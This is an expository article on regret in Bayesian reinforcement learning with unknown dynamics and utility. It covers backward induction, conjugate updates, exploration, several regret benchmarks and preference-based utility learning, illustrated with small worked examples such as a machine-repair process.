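# Regret in Bayesian reinforcement learning with unknown dynamics and unknown utility

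## Planning when the world and the goal are both uncertain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner improves its actions by trying them and observing the results. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, updates it as evidence arrives, and uses it to choose actions. The learner may be uncertain both about how the world responds to each action (the dynamics) and about how good each outcome is (the utility, often called "reward" in the literature). For example, an engineer tuning a powered leg brace does not know how the leg will move under a new setting or which gait the wearer will find comfortable. The wearer may be able to express that preference only by comparing one walk with another.

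Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe regret as the performance lost by using a learning policy instead of an optimal one from the outset. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what was to their knowledge the first regret guarantee for learners that must infer both dynamics and utility, with only a person's comparisons as evidence about the utility. Their theorem applies only in the limit as the number of trials grows, so it does not bound the loss after a hundred trials, or a million.

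### States, actions and episodes

The usual model is a Markov decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions, both finite. At each step the learner observes the current state $s$ and chooses an action $a$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities are the dynamics. "Markov" refers to the assumption that they depend only on the current state and action. Each state-action pair also has a utility $r(s,a)$. An episode is a run of a fixed number of steps $h$, the horizon, after which the world resets. The utility of an episode is the sum of the utilities at each step, and its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions. An environment is one full specification of dynamics and utility.

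A policy $\pi$ gives an action for each state and each time step. The time step matters because an investment can be worth making early in an episode and pointless at the end. The value of a policy, from state $s$ at step $j$, is the total utility to expect over the rest of the episode:

$$V_{\pi,j}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=j}^{h} r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_j = s\right].$$

Suppose a machine can be good, worn or broken, and a learner can either run it or repair it at each step. Running a good machine has utility 10, running a worn one has utility 4, and every other combination of state and action has utility 0. Running a worn machine leaves it worn. Repairing a worn machine makes it good with probability 0.8, leaves it worn with probability 0.1 and breaks it with probability 0.1. Each episode starts with a worn machine and lasts two steps.

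### Backward induction

A learner that knows the environment can find the best policy by calculation alone. The standard method starts at the last step and works back. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) trace this method to Bellman's principle of optimality. With one step left, only immediate utility matters, so the learner should run the machine, and the good, worn and broken states are worth 10, 4 and 0. One step earlier, an action is worth its immediate utility plus the expected value of the next state. Running the worn machine gives 4 + 4 = 8, and repairing it gives 0 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.4. The optimal policy is therefore to repair the worn machine and then run it, although a learner that considered only immediate utility would run it twice.

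In general, set $V^*_{h+1}(s) = 0$ and compute, for $j = h, h-1, \dots, 1$,

$$V^*_j(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_{j+1}(s') \Big].$$

The maximising actions form an optimal policy. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, backward induction needs about 2,000 multiplications, while brute force would have to evaluate $2^{100}$ deterministic policies.

The margin in the machine example is deliberately thin. If a good machine were worth 9.4 instead of 10, repair would be worth 7.92 and running twice would be better. A modest error about the dynamics would reverse the plan just as easily. Novoseller and colleagues therefore say the learner's goal is to infer dynamics and utility only as far as good decisions require.

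### Updating beliefs about an environment

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution $P(M)$ over environments $M$. After data $D$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M)\,P(M)}{\int P(D \mid M')\,P(M')\,dM'}.$$

A Bayesian update gives more weight to environments that made the data likely and less to the others. The integral this requires is often intractable, but *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes "conjugate" families of distributions, for which the update only changes a few parameters.

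A convenient family for the dynamics is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. It has a positive parameter $\phi(s')$ for each possible next state and a density proportional to $\prod_{s'} p(s')^{\phi(s')-1}$. The parameters behave like counts, because the learner adds one to $\phi(s')$ each time it sees a transition to $s'$. Its expected probability for $s'$ is $\phi(s')$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) notes that setting every parameter to 1 is a common choice without prior knowledge.

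Suppose the learner starts that way about repairing a worn machine, and knows everything else. Its expected probabilities are one third each, so repair looks worth (10 + 4 + 0)/3, about 4.7, far short of the 8 from running. It then makes 17 repairs: 14 leave the machine good, 2 leave it worn and 1 breaks it. The parameters go from (1, 1, 1) to (15, 3, 2), the expected probabilities become 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and repair now looks worth 7.5 + 0.6 = 8.1. The plan has switched, on rather slender evidence. The posterior standard deviation of the probability of a good repair is about 0.09, and a true value just two percentage points below the estimate would switch the plan back. (Expected probabilities suffice here because only one uncertain transition affects a two-step episode. In longer episodes the same unknown probability can enter several times, and then the averages alone no longer give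 the right value.)

The usual practice is to keep a separate Dirichlet for every state-action pair, assuming that the outcomes of one pair carry no information about another. This can make learning slow. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) points out that in large state spaces a learner may need many examples before it recognises that most transitions rarely occur. With 1,000 possible next states and a parameter of 1 for each, a learner that has seen the same transition 1,000 times in a row gives it a probability of only 1,001/2,000.

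For utility a Gaussian distribution plays the same part, provided that the learner receives noisy numerical readings. If its prior has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and a reading $y$ arrives with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the regression formulas in Ghavamzadeh and colleagues reduce to

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,(y - m), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \frac{v\,\sigma^2}{v+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose a learner knows the machine's dynamics but is unsure what running a good machine is worth, with prior mean 6 and variance 9. A reading of 10 with noise variance 3 moves the mean three quarters of the way to the reading, so it becomes 9, and cuts the variance to 2.25. The estimated value of repair is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.4 = 7.6, still less than 8. Two more readings of 10 would bring the mean to 9.6, the variance to 0.9 and the value of repair to 8.08, so the learner would switch to repair.

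### Exploring and exploiting

Both updates used data that only repairs could produce. A learner that held both priors and always followed the plan that looked best on average would value repair at (6 + 4)/3, about 3.3. It would run the machine instead of repairing it, so the machine would stay worn and neither estimate would change. The learner would give up 0.4 of utility in every episode.

A learner must choose between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best now, and exploring, which means taking an action for what it reveals. The simplest case of this conflict is the bandit problem, which has a single state, a horizon of one and several actions, called "arms" after the levers of slot machines. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, a steady arm pays 1/2 every time, while a risky arm pays 1 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. The risky arm is better by 1/4 per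 round on average. A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always plays whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the risky arm pays nothing on its first trial and the learner never plays it again. Later runs of bad luck can have the same effect. If the learner breaks ties in favour of the risky arm, its total chance of abandoning that arm is 1/3, so its expected loss per round approaches 1/12 rather than zero.

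An obvious fix is to pick an arm at random in a fixed fraction ε of rounds. The learner then eventually discovers its mistake, but half of its random picks still go to the steady arm, adding ε/8 to its regret per round for as long as it plays. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) attributes this problem to the method's failure to rule out actions, however unlikely they are to be optimal. Better methods explore less as the evidence gets stronger. Posterior sampling, for example, ties the amount of exploration to the spread of the posterior.

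Random exploration can fail when an episode has several steps. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock" in which one of two actions is right at each step, any wrong action ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the last step. With 20 steps, random choices reach the reward about once in a million episodes. A learner has to plan its exploration, returning to the furthest point it has reached and trying something new from there.

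The dilemma has an exact solution in principle. The learner can treat its posterior as part of the state and apply backward induction to the enlarged problem, which values information by exactly how much it is expected to add to later reward. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that hardly anyone does this because the number of combinations of state and posterior to consider grows as $S^t$ with the number of steps $t$ to look ahead. For the three-state machine and 20 steps, that is about 3.5 billion combinations.

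### How fast regret grows

Regret accumulates over episodes, and the theory deals mostly with how it grows with $N$, the number of episodes (or rounds, in a bandit). The table uses natural logarithms and omits all constants.

| Total regret grows like | Total at N = 100 | Average at N = 100 | Total at N = 1,000,000 | Average at N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
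| √N | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| log N | 4.6 | 0.046 | 13.8 | 0.000014 |

The total loss of a learner that never repairs its machine grows in proportion to $N$, because it loses as much in the millionth episode as in the first. Under √N growth, the average loss per episode tends to zero, but slowly, since halving it takes four times as many episodes. Under log N growth, nearly all the loss from learning comes early, and going from a hundred episodes to a million adds only about 9 to the total.

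The constants in a regret bound can matter more than its growth rate. Suppose that a learner can lose at most 1 per episode and that a theorem bounds its regret over N episodes by 50√N. At N = 100 the bound is 500, five times the most the learner could lose. The bound is uninformative until N exceeds 2,500.

The √N and log N rates can both hold for the same algorithm. Foster and Rakhlin show that a bandit method that prefers the arm with the highest plausible payoff has regret of order √N, up to a logarithmic factor, in every environment, and of order log N if the environment is fixed before N grows. However, the logarithmic bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the best arm and its rivals. With two arms and a gap of 0.001, even if the remaining constants are set to one, the bound is roughly 13,800 after a million rounds, whereas always playing the worse arm would give a regret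 of 1,000. The bound falls below that strategy's regret only after about 17 million rounds. A faster rate in the limit can therefore give no useful guarantee over any realistic number of trials.

### Why an unknown utility is a different problem

Uncertainty about the dynamics and uncertainty about the utility look alike formally, since in both cases data update a prior to a posterior. But Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that most Bayesian work on learning a model takes the utility as given, on the grounds that dynamics are hard to specify in advance while designers can set the reward from domain knowledge. That assumption is reasonable for a board game but often fails when the aim is to suit a person. Novoseller and colleagues cite driving and robotics as fields in which users have difficulty specifying numerical rewards.

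The deeper difference is that the learner observes transitions directly but may get only indirect evidence about utility. A learner that repairs a machine immediately sees whether the machine is good, worn or broken, and adds one to the matching count. The Gaussian update above assumed a numerical reading of utility, which may not be available. In the setting of Novoseller and colleagues, a person watches two trajectories and says which is better. With a horizon of 50, the learner sees 100 transitions but receives only one bit about utility. That bit compares the trajectories' total utilities, so the learner has to infer which steps led to the preference.

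Suppose the operator of the machine compares a successful repair followed by a run with two runs of the worn machine, and prefers the repair. If repairing has utility 0 and running a worn machine has utility 4, the learner can infer that running a good machine is worth more than 8. The learner should repair if it is worth 10 but not if it is worth 8.5, because repair then comes to only 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.4 = 7.2. Counting transitions will never distinguish these cases, and neither will repeating the same comparison if the operator answers without error. The learner needs a different comparison, one whose answer depends on whether running a good machine is worth more or less than 9.5, and it can only ask for comparisons between trajectories it has produced.

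## Defining regret when dynamics and utility are both unknown

The usual benchmark for regret is the policy that is optimal in the true environment, which a learner could pick out at the start only if it already knew both the dynamics and the utility. Let $V_M(\pi)$ be the expected utility of one episode under policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, averaged over start states, and let $V^*_M$ be the highest value that any policy reaches there. A learner $L$ chooses a policy $\pi_k$ for episode $k$ on the basis of what it has seen so far. Its per-environment regret over $N$ episodes is

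$$R_N(L, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(V^*_M - V_M(\pi_k)\big) \,\middle|\, M\right].$$

The expectation is over the transitions, the feedback and any random choices the learner makes, with the environment held fixed. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) instead uses "regret" for the sum before taking any expectation, so its regret is a random quantity.

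Bayesian regret is the average of per-environment regret over the prior $P$:

$$\mathrm{BR}_N(L) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\big[R_N(L, M)\big] = \int R_N\big(L, (p, r)\big)\, dP(p, r).$$

In the second form, the prior covers the dynamics $p$ and the utility $r$ jointly.

### A safe action and a risky one

In the following example, each episode has a single step. A safe action always gives outcome X, which has utility 0.5. A risky action gives outcome Y with probability $p$ and otherwise outcome Z, which has utility 0. The only unknowns are $p$, which is part of the dynamics, and $u$, the utility of Y. Under the learner's prior, $p$ is uniform and $u$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of $p$.

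The safe action is worth 0.5 and the risky one is worth $pu$. If $u = 0$, a benchmark that knows everything plays safe and earns 0.5. If $u = 1$, it takes the risk whenever $p$ exceeds one half, and on average it earns

$$\int_0^{1/2} 0.5\,dp + \int_{1/2}^1 p\,dp = 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625.$$

The two cases are equally likely, so the benchmark earns 0.5625 per episode. A learner that always plays safe earns 0.5 and has a Bayesian regret of 0.0625 per episode. One that always takes the risk earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and has a Bayesian regret of 0.3125.

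The small Bayesian regret of safe play is an average over very unequal cases. In three quarters of the prior, the safe action is best, so the learner loses nothing. In the remaining quarter, where $u = 1$ and $p$ is above one half, it loses $p - 0.5$, or 0.25 on average. In the environment with $p = 0.9$ and $u = 1$, the risky action is worth 0.9, so safe play loses 0.4 in every episode, more than six times its Bayesian regret.

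Regret also depends on the expected utility of the learner's choice, not on how the choice turns out. If $p = 0.4$ and $u = 1$, a learner that takes the risk and gets Y by luck earns 1, twice what the benchmark earns, but its regret for the episode is still 0.1.

Bayesian regret depends on the joint prior over dynamics and utility, so separate beliefs about each are not enough to determine it. The example assumed that $u$ and $p$ are independent. Suppose instead that the learner keeps the same uniform prior for $p$ and the same even odds for $u$, but believes that Y is valuable exactly when $p$ is above one half. The full-knowledge benchmark is then 0.625, and the Bayesian regret of safe play doubles to 0.125. If the learner instead believes that Y is valuable exactly when $p$ is below one half, the risky action is never worth more than 0.5 and safe play has no regret. Goo and Hong (2026),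 in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, allow any joint prior, including ones under which an observed transition changes what the learner believes about rewards.

### A benchmark that knows only the dynamics

A benchmark need not know everything. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, write regret in a general form, relative to an oracle with some stated information, because they consider that comparison with an oracle that knows the true environment may be too strong. With two unknowns, an obvious intermediate choice is an oracle that knows the dynamics and has only the prior over utilities. On average it earns

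$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{r \mid p}\big[V_{(p,r)}(\pi)\big]\Big] \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p,r}\Big[\max_\pi V_{(p,r)}(\pi)\Big].$$

The two expressions differ only in whether the average over utilities comes before or after the choice of policy. Because the value of a policy is linear in the utilities, the known-dynamics benchmark uses the best policy for the true dynamics and the average utilities.

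In the example, Y has an average utility of 0.5, so the risky action has an expected utility of $p/2$, which never exceeds the safe action's 0.5. The known-dynamics benchmark therefore takes the safe action whatever $p$ is, and a learner that always does the same has zero regret against it. The regret is zero even when $p = 0.9$ and $u = 1$, where the learner loses 0.4 per episode by not taking the risky action, because the benchmark is not given the utility of Y either.

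An analysis can adopt this benchmark by accident. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) considers learners that do not perceive their reward directly, such as a donor who never sees whether the donation saved a life. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the learner's observations, in order to apply standard theory, leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged, so the same policies remain best under the prior. It does change the regret, because the oracle in the new problem knows how the observable world behaves but computes rewards as though it did not know the true environment. In Kosoy's example, where no observation distinguishes a good state from a bad one, the replacement halves the benchmark's long-run reward.

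The known-dynamics benchmark isolates the loss from not knowing the dynamics, so it is useful for judging whether better measurements of the dynamics would be worth making if beliefs about utility stayed the same. But a learner can have zero regret against this benchmark without ever finding out what is worth achieving, and a learner that does find out can outperform it. In the environment with $p = 0.9$, a learner that discovers that Y is worth 1 earns 0.9 per episode from then on. Its regret is then −0.4 per episode, so success can no longer be defined as regret tending to zero.

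Letting the oracle learn about utility would fix this, but safe play would no longer have zero regret. Suppose the oracle knows that $p = 0.9$, has two episodes, and observes Y's utility whenever Y occurs. Trying the risky action first lowers its expected utility in that episode by 0.05. With probability 0.45 it finds that Y is valuable and gains 0.4 in the second episode, for an expected gain of 0.18. The oracle would therefore take the risk, and its expected total utility would be 0.13 higher than that of safe play.

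### The Bayes-optimal learner

An oracle that knows neither the dynamics nor the utility is a learner. The best such learner is the Bayes-optimal learner, which has the highest expected total utility under the prior among all rules that choose actions from the history so far. Its behavior depends on the number of episodes and on the feedback.

Suppose that the learner in the example sees the utility of Y whenever Y occurs. With six episodes or fewer, the Bayes-optimal learner always plays safe. With seven, it tries the risky action first. This trial lowers expected utility in the first episode by 0.25, and it changes later behaviour only if Y occurs and turns out to be valuable, which has probability 1/4. In that case the expected value of $p$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the risky action yields 1/6 more than the safe one in expectation in each of the six remaining episodes, a total gain of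 1 if the learner keeps taking it. The learner can also return to safe play after a run of bad outcomes, which raises the gain to 1.076 by backward induction. Multiplying by the probability of 1/4 gives an expected gain of 0.269, slightly more than the 0.25 lost in the first episode. With six episodes, the gain is 0.888 and the expected gain is only 0.222, so the learner does better by playing safe.

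Even this learner has positive regret against full knowledge. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, name the shortfall the minimum Bayesian regret. They define it as the most that anyone could expect to earn knowing the environment, minus the most that anyone could expect to earn by learning from the history:

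$$\mathrm{MBR}_N = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\big[N V^*_M\big] - \max_L\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^N V_M(\pi_k)\right] = \min_L \mathrm{BR}_N(L).$$

The result does not depend on a particular algorithm, and Gouverneur and colleagues interpret it as the difficulty inherent in a problem when the environment is unknown. In their model, the reward is a known function of an action and a random outcome. An unknown utility such as $u$ fits this model if we treat the outcome as a list of the rewards each action would give in that episode, with the unknown environment governing the list.

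The minimum Bayesian regret splits the loss of any other learner in two. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the name "Bayes-optimal regret" to the amount by which a learner falls short of the Bayes-optimal one, and they show that

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{BR}_N(L)}_{\text{Bayesian regret}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{MBR}_N}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\Big(\max_{L'} \mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_k V_M(\pi'_k)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_k V_M(\pi_k)\Big]\Big)}_{\text{Bayes-optimal regret}}.$$

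The identity follows from adding and subtracting the Bayes-optimal learner's expected utility. The table applies it to the example over seven episodes. Each entry is the total regret of the learner in its column, averaged over the prior.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's total utility | Always safe | Always risky | Bayes-optimal learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows dynamics and utility | 3.9375 | 0.4375 | 2.1875 | 0.4185 |
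| Knows only the dynamics, and does not learn | 3.5000 | 0 | 1.7500 | −0.0190 |
| Bayes-optimal learner, knows neither | 3.5190 | 0.0190 | 1.7690 | 0 |

Over seven episodes, nearly all the regret of safe play (0.4185 of 0.4375) is unavoidable. Over a longer run, most of it becomes avoidable, because the loss from learning about Y is spread over more episodes while the loss from never learning about it keeps growing. If no feedback gave any information about Y's value, the minimum Bayesian regret would also be 0.0625 per episode, however long the run.

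The Bayes-optimal benchmark is mainly useful for separating bad luck in the problem from bad design in the learner. Kleine Buening and colleagues point to its use in measuring the loss from starting with the wrong prior and the loss from approximate calculation. In both cases, the full-knowledge benchmark would mix that loss with losses that no learner could have prevented.

One practical objection to Bayes-optimal regret is that backward induction over states and posteriors soon becomes too large to carry out. Bandits with independent arms and discounted rewards are an exception, because the best choice is the arm with the highest Gittins index, a score computed for each arm separately. An upper bound on Bayesian regret partly avoids the difficulty, because it also bounds Bayes-optimal regret, which is never larger than Bayesian regret.

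The other objection is that the benchmark counts no regret for losses that result from the prior. In the environment with $p = 0.9$ and $u = 1$, the six-episode Bayes-optimal learner never tries the risky action and loses 2.4. The seven-episode learner permanently abandons the risky action if its first trial gives Z, which happens with probability 0.1, and then also loses 2.4. Both learners have zero regret by this standard, and under some priors a Bayes-optimal learner keeps failing however long it runs.

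Comparison with full knowledge has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes a learner for not knowing facts it had no means of discovering. Positive regret therefore does not necessarily mean that the learner made a mistake. But this is the only one of these benchmarks for which low regret means that the learner did nearly as well as the environment permitted under the true utility. That is the relevant standard for judging whether a learner comes to do what is worth doing, and the regret theorems for learners with both unknowns use it.

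### Average case and worst case

Bayesian regret requires a prior, and a learner may do badly in environments to which the prior gives little weight. Belomestny and colleagues state the limitation directly: a guarantee in expectation over the prior leaves room for hard environments in which the algorithm learns inefficiently. The alternative is worst-case regret, the largest per-environment regret over all the environments under consideration. A learner that makes it as small as possible achieves the minimax regret:

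$$\min_L \max_M R_N(L, M).$$

Osband and colleagues consider Bayesian regret a natural measure but acknowledge that worst-case bounds are more common. A worst-case bound is stronger, since average regret cannot exceed the maximum.

In a single episode of the example, safe play has its largest regret, 0.5, when $p = 1$ and $u = 1$. Risky play's regret also reaches 0.5, when Y is worthless or never occurs. A learner that chooses between the two with a fair coin has a regret of at most 0.25 in any environment. No rule has a lower maximum, so the minimax regret is 0.25. Under the original prior, however, the coin has a Bayesian regret of 0.1875, three times that of safe play.

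Bayesian regret equals worst-case regret when an algorithm has the same regret in every environment. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, give an example in which actions are points in a ball, rewards are linear, and the unknown parameter is a direction drawn uniformly at random. By symmetry, posterior sampling has the same regret for each direction, so the two measures are equal. They can differ significantly only if regret varies a good deal between environments, as it does for safe play above.

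Bayesian and minimax regret are also connected through the choice of prior. If an opponent picks the prior to make the minimum Bayesian regret as large as possible, that regret can equal the minimax regret. In the one-episode example, the opponent can put half the probability on $p = 1$, $u = 1$ and half on $u = 0$. Both actions are then worth 0.5 on average and full knowledge is worth 0.75, so the minimum Bayesian regret is 0.25, the same as the minimax regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this equality for finite sets of environments with known rewards. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends it to unknown stochastic rewards and to infinite sets of environments, provided that the set is compact and regret is bounded and varies continuously with the environment.

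Bongole and colleagues use the equality to turn a Bayesian regret bound that holds under every prior into a bound on minimax regret. This shows that some learner has low regret in every environment, but not that a particular Bayesian learner does, because a Bayesian learner changes its behaviour with the prior. In the one-episode example, the Bayes-optimal learner has a Bayesian regret of at most 0.25 under every prior, provided it is given that prior. With the original prior it plays safe, which can lead to a regret of 0.5. The same can happen with the opponent's prior, because the two actions tie under it and safe play is again Bayes-optimal. Only choosing by coin toss keeps regret to 0.25 in every environment.

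The worst prior is usually not the one that looks most neutral. For a two-armed bandit whose arms pay 1 or nothing, with rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, Kleine Buening and colleagues found a worst prior in which each arm's chance of paying follows roughly a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution. This puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform distribution does. In small tests with 16 possible environments, the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the policy optimal under a uniform prior.

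### Discounted value

Much of the theory of general environments has no episodes, so nothing resets the world after a mistake. It typically weights the utility at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, for a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and compares discounted totals. From the first step, the gap between the optimal policy and the learner is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r^*_t - r_t\big)\right],$$

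where $r^*_t$ is the utility under the optimal policy and the factor $1-\gamma$ turns the sum into a weighted average. Kosoy defines Bayesian regret as a gap of this kind averaged over the prior, and studies it as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For a fixed $\gamma$ the gap reveals little about the distant future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, everything from step 500 onwards carries less than 1 per cent of the weight, so a learner could lose the maximum of 1 at every later step and still have a gap below 0.01. Its cumulative regret would grow in proportion to time.

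One can also measure the gap at each step, as the difference between the best discounted value obtainable from the current history and the value the learner will obtain. This measure excludes losses that past actions have made unavoidable. Once a learner has fallen into a trap from which no policy can recover, the best obtainable value is as low as the learner's own, so the gap is zero. Cumulative regret continues to include the loss because its benchmark policy avoided the trap.

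The two criteria can conflict even for an agent with nothing to learn. Suppose pressing a button gives a single reward of 3 and ends all further reward, while not pressing it gives a reward of 1 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.5$, pressing is worth 3 and never pressing is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the optimal discounted policy presses. After 1,000 steps, that policy has a total reward of 3, when never pressing would have given 1,000. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) states more generally that without the possibility of recovery, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. A vanishing gap in discounted value therefore implies sublinear regret only under extra conditions on the environment and the discounting.

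### The final policy

Cumulative regret counts every episode, including those spent on experiments. Sometimes only the policy at the end matters. Simple regret is the loss of the policy $\hat\pi_N$ that the learner recommends after $N$ episodes:

$$\mathrm{SR}_N(L, M) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_M - V_M(\hat\pi_N) \,\big|\, M\big].$$

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use this measure for a learner that knows neither the dynamics nor the utility and receives comparisons between trajectories. They are motivated by tuning generative models, where people usually judge the finished system and care little how it behaved during training. They call the measure simple Bayesian regret, but their definition takes the expectation only over trajectories, so the average over the prior has to be added.

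In the environment with $p = 0.9$ and $u = 1$, a learner that alternates between the two actions for 100 episodes has a cumulative regret of 50 × 0.4 = 20. By then it has seen the risky action succeed about 45 times in 50, so it recommends that action with near certainty and its simple regret is practically zero. Low simple regret can therefore accompany high cumulative regret. Inferring low simple regret from low cumulative regret is safer, because a learner that recommends one of its $N$ past policies uniformly at random has an expected simple regret of exactly its cumulative regret divided by $N$.

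The appropriate measure of regret depends on who bears the burden of the experiments. A simulated robot can fall a thousand times with little consequence, but a person wearing a leg brace has to walk every gait the learner tries. For cases like the leg brace, Novoseller and colleagues assume that running an experiment is as burdensome as asking for a preference, so they count every trajectory toward regret.

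### Regret for a pair of policies

A learner that relies on comparisons must run two policies to get one answer. Novoseller and colleagues charge it for both. Over $T$ time steps with horizon $h$, their Bayesian regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\lceil T/(2h)\rceil} \sum_{s} p_0(s)\Big(2V_{\pi^*,1}(s) - V_{\pi_{i1},1}(s) - V_{\pi_{i2},1}(s)\Big)\right],$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy in the true environment, and $\pi_{i1}$ and $\pi_{i2}$ are the two policies in comparison $i$. The bracket is just the ordinary regret of one policy plus that of the other. Its benchmark has full knowledge, and the outer expectation includes the average over the joint prior.

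The sum has this upper limit because each comparison uses two trajectories of $h$ steps. With a horizon of 50, 10,000 time steps give 100 comparisons. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025), which concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the same two-policy sum but defines $T$ as the number of comparisons. At a horizon of 50, a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ therefore means $10\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ comparisons in the first convention and $\sqrt{N}$ in the second.

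Counting both policies toward regret is a choice. If a person could look at two drafts, use the better one and discard the other, it would be reasonable to count only the better draft. That would make less sense for the brace, because the wearer has to walk with both gaits.

The two-policy form also shows how much regret the learner incurs by asking a question. In the environment with $p = 0.9$ and $u = 1$, suppose the learner no longer sees any utilities and is told only which of two outcomes a person prefers. Playing safe twice has regret 0.8 and yields X both times, so the answer carries no information. Playing safe once and risky once has regret 0.4. With probability 0.9 the person then compares X with Y, and the learner can tell from a reliable answer whether Y has utility 1 or 0. Playing risky twice has zero regret, but the learner cannot yet know that, and it would usually learn nothing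 from the answer because the person would be comparing Y with Y.

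## What feedback lets the utility be learned

A learner that only compares Y with Y will not find out what Y is worth, however many episodes it runs, because every answer would be the same under a different utility. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this observation into a test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The test considers two utilities that would produce the same data, even in unlimited amounts. If the same policies are best under both, the learner does not need to tell them apart. Otherwise, it may never find the best policy. Their theorems concern discounted tasks with no fixed end, but the test works equally well for episodes with a fixed horizon.

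### Numbers for steps and for whole trajectories

The most informative feedback is a numerical reading of utility at every step. If the readings have independent errors with mean zero, their average approaches the true value, so the learner eventually learns the utility of every state-action pair it keeps visiting. Pairs that no policy can reach stay unknown, but they don't affect regret.

The learner may instead see only one number per episode, the total utility $G(\tau)$ of the trajectory $\tau$. Sometimes these totals still reveal the utility of each step. In the machine example, two runs of the worn machine total 8, so each run is worth 4. A run of the worn machine followed by a repair totals 4, so the repair is worth 0. A successful repair followed by a run totals 10, so running a good machine is worth 10.

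The totals do not always separate in this way. If every episode consists of a cutting stage and then a polishing stage, adding 2 to the utility of every cutting action and subtracting 2 from every polishing action leaves all totals unchanged. This is a case of potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the utility of moving from $s$ to $s'$ by $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over a trajectory, these changes add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that trajectory totals determine the utility except for shaping of this kind, with zero potential at the start, and the utility of unreachable transitions.

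For choosing a policy, neither matters. The value of a policy is an average of trajectory totals,

$$V_M(\pi) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \pi, p)\, G(\tau),$$

so a learner that knows the totals and the dynamics can rank all policies without knowing how any total divides into steps. The division would start to matter if someone changed the process, for example by letting episodes end after cutting.

### Preferences without noise

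A preference between two trajectories contains less information than their total utilities. Adding a constant $c$ to the utility of every step adds $ch$ to the total of every trajectory, so comparisons can't be used to detect it. But it also adds $ch$ to the value of every policy, so the best policy and the regret stay the same. This is only true when the horizon $h$ is fixed. If one way of doing a task takes 3 steps and totals 6, and another takes 10 steps and totals 5, adding 1 per step changes the totals to 9 and 15 and reverses the ranking.

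Multiplying every utility by the same positive number also leaves every ranking and the best policy unchanged, but it multiplies the regret by that number. A learner with error-free comparisons can therefore find the best policy in some environments but never learn the size of its regret.

Other ambiguities can make regret grow linearly with the number of episodes. Suppose the safe action gives X, the risky one gives Y with probability 0.6 and Z otherwise, and the learner knows this. The person reliably ranks Y above X above Z. We can shift and scale the utility so that Y is worth 1, Z is worth 0, and X is worth $x$, between 0 and 1. The risky action is then worth 0.6, so the safe action is better if $x = 0.9$ and worse if $x = 0.3$. The person gives the same answers in both cases, so the learner behaves the same way in both. Each safe choice loses 0.3 if $x = 0.3$, and each risky choice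 loses 0.3 if $x = 0.9$. Over $N$ episodes the two regrets sum to $0.3N$, so at least one of them is $0.15N$ or more.

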